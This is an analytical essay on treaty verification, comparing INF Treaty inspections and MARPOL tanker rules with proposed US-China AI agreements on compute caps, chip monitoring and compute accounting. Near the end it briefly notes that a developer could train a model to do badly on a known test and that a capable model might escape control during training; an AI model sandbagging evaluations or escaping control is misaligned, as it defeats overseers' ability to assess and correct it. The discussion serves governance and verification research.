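In most of the cases so far, trouble over inspection left a restriction weaker than its text or narrower than its first drafts. Negotiators can also respond by forbidding more, or by regulating something that inspectors can see more easily. The United States and the Soviet Union forbade more in the INF Treaty of 1987. In the 1970s, governments trying to keep oil out of the sea began regulating how tankers were built.

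### From a hundred warheads to none

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both countries give up all such missiles. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) describes mixed motives for this "zero option". Some officials wanted to win over the European public, some thought zero was the safest outcome for NATO, and some seem to have liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

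In the spring of 1987, a draft treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union would have removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe but let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere. Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on the missiles that July.

The remaining hundred warheads would have been hard to check. They would have allowed the Soviet Union about 33 SS-20s, at three warheads each. Dewey (1987) points out in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that American satellites counted missile canisters and garages, not missiles, and that estimates of spare missiles ran from one to five per launcher.

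Suppose the Soviet Union keeps its 33 lawful missiles and hides 20 more, and on any given day American intelligence has a 10 per cent chance of seeing each missile. To prove a violation of the limit by counting, it must see at least 34 of the 53 on the same day, which will practically never happen. Under a total ban, one sighting is enough to prove a violation, and the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 hidden missiles on a given day is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

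Negotiators could have narrowed this gap by restricting where lawful missiles could be kept. The United States wanted all the Soviet ones at a single base near Novosibirsk, so that a missile anywhere else would be a violation. But lawful missiles need factories, spare parts, trained crews and test flights, and a government could use all of these for hidden missiles too. The total ban also covered production and flight tests, so a government that hid missiles would have had less reason each year to trust that they worked.

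The 10 per cent chance is too high for a missile that stays in a tunnel. Dewey described a hypothetical case in which the Soviet Union had 800 SS-20 launchers but the United States believed it had 440. A total ban would not by itself have revealed the other 360.

### Why the ban covered conventional missiles

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), stresses the importance of defining the missiles by range instead of armament. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had argued for keeping some missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him.

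The conventional and nuclear versions of a land-based cruise missile could look as much alike as those of the Tomahawk, which START later left out. The INF Treaty banned both versions, so a country could not explain away a missile in a satellite photograph by saying it was conventional.

The INF Treaty did not ban nuclear warheads themselves. Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, notes that the text mentions them only to exempt them from destruction. The treaty banned some non-nuclear weapons but let both countries keep the nuclear part of the weapons they destroyed.

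The ban on missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres had a different origin. Bohlen and colleagues report that the United States first wanted to limit these missiles to support the main agreement, since they could hit many of the same targets as longer-range ones if placed far enough forward. The Soviet Union eventually gave up 239 SS-23s, although it said they could fly only 400 kilometres. That concession resulted more from bargaining and the fear of substitutes than from verification.

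### Washington retreats

In March 1987 the United States asked for the right to inspect any suspect facility at short notice, with no right of refusal. An official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*) that the Soviet Union could in principle demand to see the CIA's headquarters. He expected both sides to show restraint, because the United States would then demand to see the KGB's. Few American officials believed that Moscow would accept the whole plan.

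In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more inspection than the United States was prepared for. At the end of August, a month after Gorbachev accepted the worldwide ban, American negotiators withdrew much of their demand for inspection.

| | American demand, March 1987 | American position, late August 1987 | Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile factories and depots | About 200 resident monitors at 6 to 14 facilities | No permanent monitoring | Up to 30 monitors outside one plant in each country |
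| Short-notice inspection | Any suspect facility, with no refusal | A handful of declared facilities chosen in advance, none of them in Europe | An annual quota at listed bases, support facilities and former missile sites |
| Destruction of missiles | Inspectors present | Inspectors present | Inspectors present |

Officials said that a total ban needed less inspection. "It is easier to detect cheating if there are no missiles around, obviously," one told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*). There would be no lawful production to count, and the factories would have to be dismantled.

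This explains why the United States gave up its monitors at factories, but not why it gave up visits to suspect sites. Under a total ban, the main violation left to look for is a missile hidden at an undeclared site, which monitors at declared factories would not find. A better explanation is that the American government wanted to protect its own secrets. In March, critics had worried about Soviet visits to secret defence plants, and Senator Dale Bumpers had said that Congress would need to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private ones. These worries mattered little while Moscow seemed certain to refuse inspections, but they became serious once Gorbachev agreed. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of American fears about stealth technology.

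It is unclear from the dates how much each reason counted, because Gorbachev had accepted both intrusive inspection and the worldwide ban before the August retreat. Time magazine called the change extraordinary for Reagan, who had attacked SALT II for its weak verification before he became president. Washington accepted a broader ban with narrower inspection rights, and the ban's breadth partly made up for the lost rights.

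### The factory at Votkinsk

Within weeks, a Soviet disclosure late in the talks weakened the argument that a ban makes factory monitors unnecessary. The Soviet Union revealed that the first stage of the SS-20 was in effect identical to that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, assembled both missiles and would stay open, and the two were similar enough for one to conceal the other. Bohlen and colleagues believe that the treaty would have failed if the negotiators had not found a way to deal with this problem.

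The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live at Votkinsk and watch the plant's gates and perimeter day and night. They could not enter the plant, but they checked that no SS-20 left it disguised as an SS-25. Soviet inspectors similarly watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The arrangement could last 13 years.

Ten-person teams also visited the other listed sites, 130 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side, to check the initial inventory. They watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that all missile activity had stopped. Each country could make 20 short-notice visits a year during the treaty's first three years, 15 a year during the next five and 10 a year during the last five, for a total of 185. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

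Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, said in a talk published by the National Academies Press that the inspection system was not "anyplace, anytime". His inspectors could visit only listed sites. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* acknowledged that nobody could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden a missile somewhere. In a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, claimed only high confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any period without a real prospect that the United States would notice. He credited this partly to the clarity of the treaty's text.

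A few hidden SS-20s would also have been worth little to a country with thousands of warheads on intercontinental missiles. Coe and Vaynman warn that a limit of zero makes each hidden weapon more valuable, but that warning therefore applied less to a ban on these missiles than it would to a ban on all nuclear weapons.

### When a sighting was no longer enough

The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge.

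A photograph of an SS-20 would have proved a violation because both governments knew what the missile looked like and how far it flew. The 9M729 was new. When the Russian military displayed its launcher and canister to journalists and foreign officers in January 2019 and stated that its maximum range was 480 kilometres, the audience could not check that figure by looking.

One of the treaty's exemptions also made the flight tests ambiguous. Missiles meant for ships and aircraft were legal, so a country could test them on land from a fixed launcher built only for tests. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Separately, the first tests could pass for work on a naval missile and the second for work on a permitted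 short-range one. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but it withheld most of its evidence from the public to protect its sources.

Russia also complained about a look-alike. American missile defences in Romania used a version of the Mk 41 launcher, which on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the land version could not fire them without changes, including to its software. Ryan thought Russia had violated the treaty if press reports about its missile were right, but that the United States had come very close to violating it too. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal. Later that month the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land.

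Continuing the old inspections would probably not have saved the treaty, because inspectors could visit only the sites that the two countries had listed for their 1980s missiles. Both governments had also found reasons to want the banned weapons. In 2017 Vladimir Putin complained that the treaty had amounted to unilateral disarmament, since the Soviet Union had given up its land-based missiles while the United States kept similar ones at sea and on aircraft.

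### Oil at sea and tanks in port

An empty tanker floats too high to sail safely, so its crew pumps seawater into some of its tanks as ballast. Crews used to put this water in tanks that had just carried oil. Before loading the next cargo, they pumped it overboard, along with much of the oil that had stuck to the tank walls.

From 1954, governments tried to limit tankers' oil discharges directly. Under the rules in force by 1978, a tanker more than 50 nautical miles from land could release up to 60 litres of oil per nautical mile, and no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity on a voyage. A tanker that could carry 150,000 tonnes could therefore release 10 tonnes per voyage. To prove a violation, a government had to find the oil, connect it to a particular ship and show how much that ship had released. An aerial photograph might show a slick behind a tanker, but not whether the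 tanker had released 60 litres of oil per mile or 90. Outside coastal waters, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and many of these countries had little reason to pursue their own shipowners over pollution on another country's coast.

The MARPOL convention, agreed in 1973 and revised in 1978, kept limits on discharges but added rules about equipment. Large new tankers had to have segregated ballast tanks. As USC Dornsife's *Who Calls the Shots on Ships’ Pollution?* explains, these tanks hold only sea water, so the ballast contains no oil when the crew pumps it out. Many older tankers could instead install equipment that washes the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil, which leaves less residue.

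The equipment rules and the discharge limits applied to the same countries during the same period, and shipowners could save money by breaking either. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) uses this as a natural experiment and finds much higher compliance with the equipment rules. By the early 1990s, more than 90 per cent of large crude-oil tankers had the equipment required for their age. In the 1970s, tankers commonly released several times the permitted amount of oil. George Downs and his colleagues warn that high compliance may mean only that a treaty requires little, but that is an unlikely explanation here. Separate ballast tanks were expensive and took up space that could have held cargo, and owners gained nothing from them except permission to trade.

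The equipment rules also changed who could enforce the convention. A shipyard, an insurer and the company that certified the ship's design all had to cooperate before a new tanker could sail, and none of them gained much by helping an owner evade the rules. Once in service, the ship had to carry a certificate. In Hong Kong, the requirement covers every oil tanker of 150 gross tonnage or more, according to its Legislative Council. Inspectors in any member's port could ask for the certificate, look at the tanks and detain a ship that did not comply, and an owner feared a week's delay in port more than a small fine. A country with polluted beaches no longer had to persuade the ship's home country to prosecute.

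In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) attributes the success to rules that coerced compliance by preventing most violations. Captains were tempted to break discharge limits on every voyage, but owners made the decision about ballast tanks only once, at the shipyard, while other people were watching.

Politics deserves some of the credit. Mitchell (1993) describes how leadership passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and had far more power over other countries. A weak country proposing the same ballast tanks might have failed. But American pressure cannot easily explain the gap between the two rules unless the United States pressed much harder for one than for the other.

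The compliance figures also cover only ships' equipment, so they don't measure how much oil ships discharge. A tanker with all the right equipment can still discharge oily water from washing its cargo tanks or from its engine room.

### Choosing something better to regulate

Both agreements moved the restriction from something hard to check to something easier to check. This strengthens a rule only if the new object is closely tied to the harm. Ballast that never touches oil cannot carry oil into the sea. In 1987, land-based intermediate-range missiles were nearly as good a proxy for a sudden nuclear attack on Europe because, as Ryan observes, there were few other ways to deliver a warhead that far so quickly. Missile launchers were a poor proxy for warheads because countries could put more warheads on each missile.

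The new object also has to be hard to replace or bypass. A tanker's hull meets this condition because the shipowner cannot rearrange it between ports, whereas a crew can turn a valve. Other rules require ships to install systems that treat ballast water to kill foreign organisms, but crews still commonly bypass them, according to a shipping industry adviser cited in Maritime Professional's *Vessel Ballast Water Management*. An inspector who finds such a system on board therefore learns little about whether anyone uses it. The INF Treaty became easier to get around as cruise missiles on ships and aircraft improved, because they could legally threaten many of the same targets.

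Finally, someone with access to what the rule now restricts must have a reason to act on a violation. The United States had good reason to watch the gates at Votkinsk, and countries that suffered from oil spills had good reason to inspect tankers in their ports. If the equipment rules had let only the country of registration check a tanker for ballast tanks, they might have failed in much the same way as the limits on discharges.

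Rules that regulate something easier to see usually restrict harmless or useful things as well. A captain who carefully kept the oil on board still needed a ship with the new equipment. The INF Treaty denied both countries conventional missiles that their armed forces later wanted. Ryan writes that Donald Rumsfeld, as defense secretary, looked into putting conventional warheads on submarine missiles to strike distant terrorists quickly, partly because the United States had no land-based medium-range missiles. Broad bans on AI hardware or research would also restrict harmless or useful work.

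This drawback can grow after the agreement is signed. The 1987 INF Treaty banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, which made violations easier to prove, and few officers would miss the conventional ones. Thirty years later, other countries had built missiles of the same range and conventional missiles had become more useful, so people in both the American and Russian governments had a reason to want the treaty gone.

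## What proposed AI agreements would limit and measure

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about AI incidents and, according to an American official, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Detailed limits exist only in proposals, most of which would restrict or monitor computing power because it is easier to observe than an AI system's capabilities.

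### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

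In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to create a channel for incidents, which one government might use if an AI agent from its country broke into computers in the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report incidents.

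Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first session of the US-China dialogue on AI in September. A report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the date of the next session. It is unclear whether it took place.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard because an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

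The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of them. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

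The United States limits China's access to AI hardware without China's consent. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened scrutiny of chip exports and moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese negotiator who hears a proposal to limit computing power will probably think of these rules first.

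### Training compute, chips and clusters

A current AI model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. A developer trains the model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

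Developers train large models on specialised AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a common unit of comparison, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. One H100 at full speed would need 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s at half speed, a more realistic rate, would need about 23 days. The chips can share the work efficiently only if fast connections join them into a cluster.

People who want an AI agreement worry about what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. But nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers also have no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Developers can, however, estimate training compute before a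 run begins, and a model trained with more compute is usually more capable than one trained with less using the same methods.

Compute also leaves physical evidence. The most advanced models need thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies make, and large data centres use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can learn something about a data centre without entering it. Compute is therefore easier to observe than capability, but to be a good proxy it must also stay closely tied to the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

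### The draft agreement of 2025

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation. Its leaders expect artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. Scher and colleagues, from MIRI's governance team, published their draft in November 2025. They propose a halt that could last for decades, led by the United States and China and eventually covering every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

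A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. Its writers warn that they are not policymakers and that many of the numbers are guesses. The details still matter to people who think the institute's fears are exaggerated, because a milder limit on compute would need many of the same definitions.

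The annotated treaty begins with a ban on developing superintelligence "by any means", which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so the treaty presumes that a developer who exceeds the compute limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. The need to verify broadens the restriction here, because a company that exceeds the limits without permission breaks the rules even if it is training a model to design medicines. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the owner's purpose still matters.

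**Training caps.** The treaty's rules depend on how much compute is used for training, with a lower cap for post-training (further training of an existing model). The last column shows how long 16 H100s running at half speed would take to perform each amount of compute.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Less than 15 days |
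| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with possible monitoring | 15 days to 4 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 4 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 months |

The main cap is below the compute already used to train some freely available models. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

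For a run in the middle range, the developer must give a new international agency all the training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the developer may begin, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. It can also halt a run if the model shows worrying abilities. These duties apply to many harmless projects because a monitor cannot tell them from dangerous ones without inspecting them. The ban on superintelligence also covers runs below 10²² FLOP, but nobody checks whether they comply.

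The treaty specifies how to count operations. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so developers could otherwise argue about how much each operation should count. The agency would use the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into facilities they have declared to the agency. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The agency could order a country to use fewer sites if there were too many to monitor.

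This rule is much broader than the restriction it supports, covering chips that hospitals use to read scans and chips that run existing chatbots. The rule is this broad so that a large cluster found anywhere it does not allow would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what the cluster had been computing. For the same reason, the United States demanded in 1987 that the Soviet Union keep its lawful missiles at one base. Under the treaty, parties should also avoid housing other computers alongside AI chips, which would reduce the unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

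Scher and colleagues would also track new chips from the factory, and would use intelligence agencies, company records and electricity data to find existing ones. They argue that voluntary registration would not be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Countries outside the agreement would lose all access to AI chips.

The draft forbids research that would make general AI models more capable and research that would endanger verification. For example, a technique for training a large model on many small, distant clusters might be harmless in itself but would make the chip limits much less useful. This is the clearest case of verification broadening the ban, since some research would be forbidden only because it helps people avoid detection.

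In practice, the research ban might restrict much less than its text prohibits, because researchers can develop an idea on paper or test it on a few chips without either showing up in satellite images or electricity use. Scher and colleagues propose relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest forbidden research. These checks would become less useful if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, because questioning a scientist about secret work is easier than finding every copy of a program.

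**Inspections and exemptions.** Agency staff would have regular access to declared facilities. A challenge inspection would need a majority vote of a 15-member executive council, a "green light" rule like the one in the nuclear test ban. The council could also vote by two-thirds to exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the main cap. Exemptions reduce the burden on harmless uses, but each one adds a distinction that inspectors must check.

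The agency's director-general could immediately change the training caps, the cluster limit or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it by a majority of members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. Scher and colleagues describe a different council that would begin with only the United States and China. Those two countries would find it easier to accept, but a disagreement between them could block updates to the limits.

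### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

The draft needs a way to revise its thresholds because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer can do with T FLOP what would have required

T × gᵗ

FLOP at the start. The number in the treaty stays the same, but the restriction becomes weaker every year.

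Scher and colleagues take g = 3 from a 2024 study of progress in language models, in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to values of g between 1.8 and 5.3. The table shows how much a cap would loosen at the bottom of that range, at the central estimate and at a rate slightly above the top.

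| Years after the cap begins | g = 1.8 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 5.8 times | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 | 19 times | 243 times | 7,776 times |

At g = 3, it would take about 15 months before a training run at the 10²⁴ cap could match a model that had needed as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. It would take nine months at g = 6 and more than two years at g = 1.8.

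These figures are a rough guide at best. Ho's data end in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on newer kinds of post-training, and they measure how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. An agency that assumed steady progress and revised its caps once a year could miss a change of that size.

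A cap might change g. Some improvements help mainly in very large runs, and developers barred from such runs would not benefit from them. But developers who cannot use more compute have a stronger reason to use what they have efficiently, much as SALT I limited launchers but left the superpowers free to put more warheads on each missile. It is hard to know which effect would be larger without trying a cap.

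The agency would have to divide its thresholds by g every year to keep the restriction equally strict. At g = 3, the cluster limit would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and to about half of one after three. Inspectors who began with large data centres would soon have to visit small companies and university laboratories. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring data centres would eventually not be enough and that ordinary people's computers could become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

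This is their main argument for limiting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. A perfect research ban would bring g down to 1 and stop the loosening. An imperfect ban would only slow it, which matters if the halt lasts for decades. If secret research and accidental discoveries kept g at 1.2, the cap would permit about 38 times as much after 20 years. Inspectors can check the compute limit fairly well, but the limit depends on a research ban that they can check only poorly.

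### What a training cap leaves out

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. The annotated treaty applies its lower cap of 10²³ FLOP to post-training, and it counts all further training of pre-treaty models as post-training. But developers can improve a model without changing its parameters, by writing better instructions, connecting it to a search engine or building software that divides a large job into steps. The treaty's definition of training methods explicitly excludes prompting and other techniques that do not change the parameters.

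A model can also do better if it uses more compute when it runs. It might reason about a question for an hour instead of a minute, or produce a hundred answers and have another program choose the best. None of this counts as training compute. Scher and colleagues mention the "reasoning" models that OpenAI introduced in 2024 as an early sign that developers may depend less on training compute in future.

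The draft would monitor large clusters that run existing models but would not cap how much they run. Its stated reasons are that people should keep the benefits of current AI and that controls on running models would require more invasive measures. The second reason resembles the one for leaving underground explosions out of the 1963 test ban, although here the first alone would probably justify the omission. How much the omission matters depends on when an agreement begins. A halt on new training is enough if no existing model is dangerous, however long it runs. If one already is, the draft comes too late, and it acknowledges that governments would then have to control both training and running models.

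A cap on each training run also gives developers a reason to divide a project into smaller runs, as Russia may have done with its troops during Zapad 2017. The annotated treaty forbids owners to split up a cluster or rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but neither its definitions nor its article on training includes a rule for adding together successive runs on the same model. The agency would probably notice that runs in the middle range were connected, since it receives the code, but it would not see smaller runs. Counting all the training a model had ever received would close much of this gap, but it would require every developer to keep records from the first small experiment.

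### Choosing what to limit

The simplest response to this uncertainty is a lower cap. At g = 3, a cap ten times as strict takes about 2.1 years to become as loose as the original, and at g = 6 about 1.3 years. Scher and colleagues prefer a low cap because they think setting it too high would do much more harm than setting it too low. But a lower cap also bans more harmless work. ESM3, a 2024 model that helps scientists design proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developers would have needed an exemption from a 10²⁴ cap. A cap of 10²³ would also have covered many smaller scientific models. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely would see little reason to accept a lower cap.

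Caps that can be revised as the technology changes need not start so low. Most Cold War arms treaties had no comparable mechanism. But a country that signs a revisable treaty does not know what it will have to give up in five years, and its parliament may refuse to ratify limits that an international council can tighten by majority vote. Companies would also press the council to raise the caps, and they would often know more about the newest methods than the agency did. A formula fixed in advance, such as halving the caps every year, would leave less room for pressure, but the caps would be wrong whenever progress was faster or slower than the negotiators expected.

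Hardware limits rely on the easiest thing to count, but they also restrict running models, which a training cap does not. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of current AI. A country that leaves the agreement could therefore start a forbidden training run quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled industry might take a decade or more. Other countries would have much less time to respond to a violation, so early detection becomes more important. Hardware limits also affect nearly everyone who uses AI, and China would have to accept them from a country that already restricts its supply of chips.

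Research limits address the cause of the loosening, but they would be the hardest part to defend in a free society. Scher and colleagues hope to keep them narrow but concede that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The boundary would be difficult to draw, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. A scientist who is unsure whether a project is legal may drop it, and inspection reports would not record the lost work.

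Some critics would rather regulate what models can do than how much compute they use. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so limits on compute are likely to fail. Rules based on capability tests would not restrict a large but harmless model and could catch a small dangerous one. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed combining the two approaches, with compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination. The draft does something similar in its middle range, where the agency can stop a run if it sees worrying abilities.

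Tests have their own verification problem. They show what a model did during the test, but a better-prepared user may later get more out of it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. Inspectors would need access to a company's most valuable secret, the model itself, and would learn nothing about models the company had not shown them. Above all, testing comes after at least part of the training. People who believe a sufficiently capable model could escape control during training will not accept a rule that restricts it only after a test, though a test before release may be early enough for those mainly worried about misuse by criminals. The current talks are closer to this second view, since Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

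The least demanding option is advance notice without a cap. Each government would tell the other before a company began a training run above an agreed size, much as European governments give notice of large military exercises. The European Union's AI Act already applies a related rule to companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. A notice rule would barely burden harmless uses, and a government could accept it without giving up any model it wants.

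An agreement that only required notice of training runs would leave both countries free to build whatever they liked. A government that expected to win the race might give notice of every run and carry on. But the two countries would have to agree on how to count FLOP, when to count two runs as one, and how closely a company's estimate should match the final total. A later cap could use the same rules. To avoid the kind of delay that affected data on Soviet test sites, negotiators could start exchanging data about training runs before they settled on a limit. Each side would first have to decide how much it could reveal about its largest runs.

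## Access, secrecy and judgement in proposed AI agreements

Even a rule that only requires notice of large training runs needs someone to check the notices. Daley builds his argument around such a rule, under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed amount of compute, and neither could carry one out without monitoring.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declarations are true and that it is doing no undeclared computing, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. In Iraq before 1991, nuclear inspectors did the first job well, checking the declared fuel, but missed the undeclared weapons work.

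### How inspectors would check a data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same methods and gives more attention to visits by inspectors. The readiness column below is based on these two papers.

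| Method | What it can show | What else it may reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | National computing capacity, layout of the site | Usable now |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Needs more secure chips |
| Power meters | How hard the chips are working | When a laboratory runs its experiments, how often equipment fails | Needs development |
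| Devices that read network traffic | What the chips exchange | Code, data or the model itself, without strong protection | Needs development |
| Records kept by the chips | Which programs ran | The same | Needs development, and perhaps new chips |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether the declaration of that work is true | The same | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations of any kind | Anything the person knows | Usable now, with uncertain results |

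Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video inspection as somewhat less established and less invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspection ready for use, but too labour-intensive to be continuous. Miles Brundage and his colleagues define a stricter kind of audit that would add short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and tests that destroy sampled hardware. They do not think it is feasible yet.

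A chip could also help to prove its location. A server sends it a question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and using several servers can narrow the area. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from somewhere else, which Scher and Thiergart see as the main security problem.

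Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they compute. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours on H100s at half speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors must account for more than 92 per cent of them to rule out such a run. With 100,000 H100s, they must account for more than 99 per cent. Large plutonium plants pose the same difficulty, since a small percentage error there can leave enough plutonium for several bombs unaccounted for.

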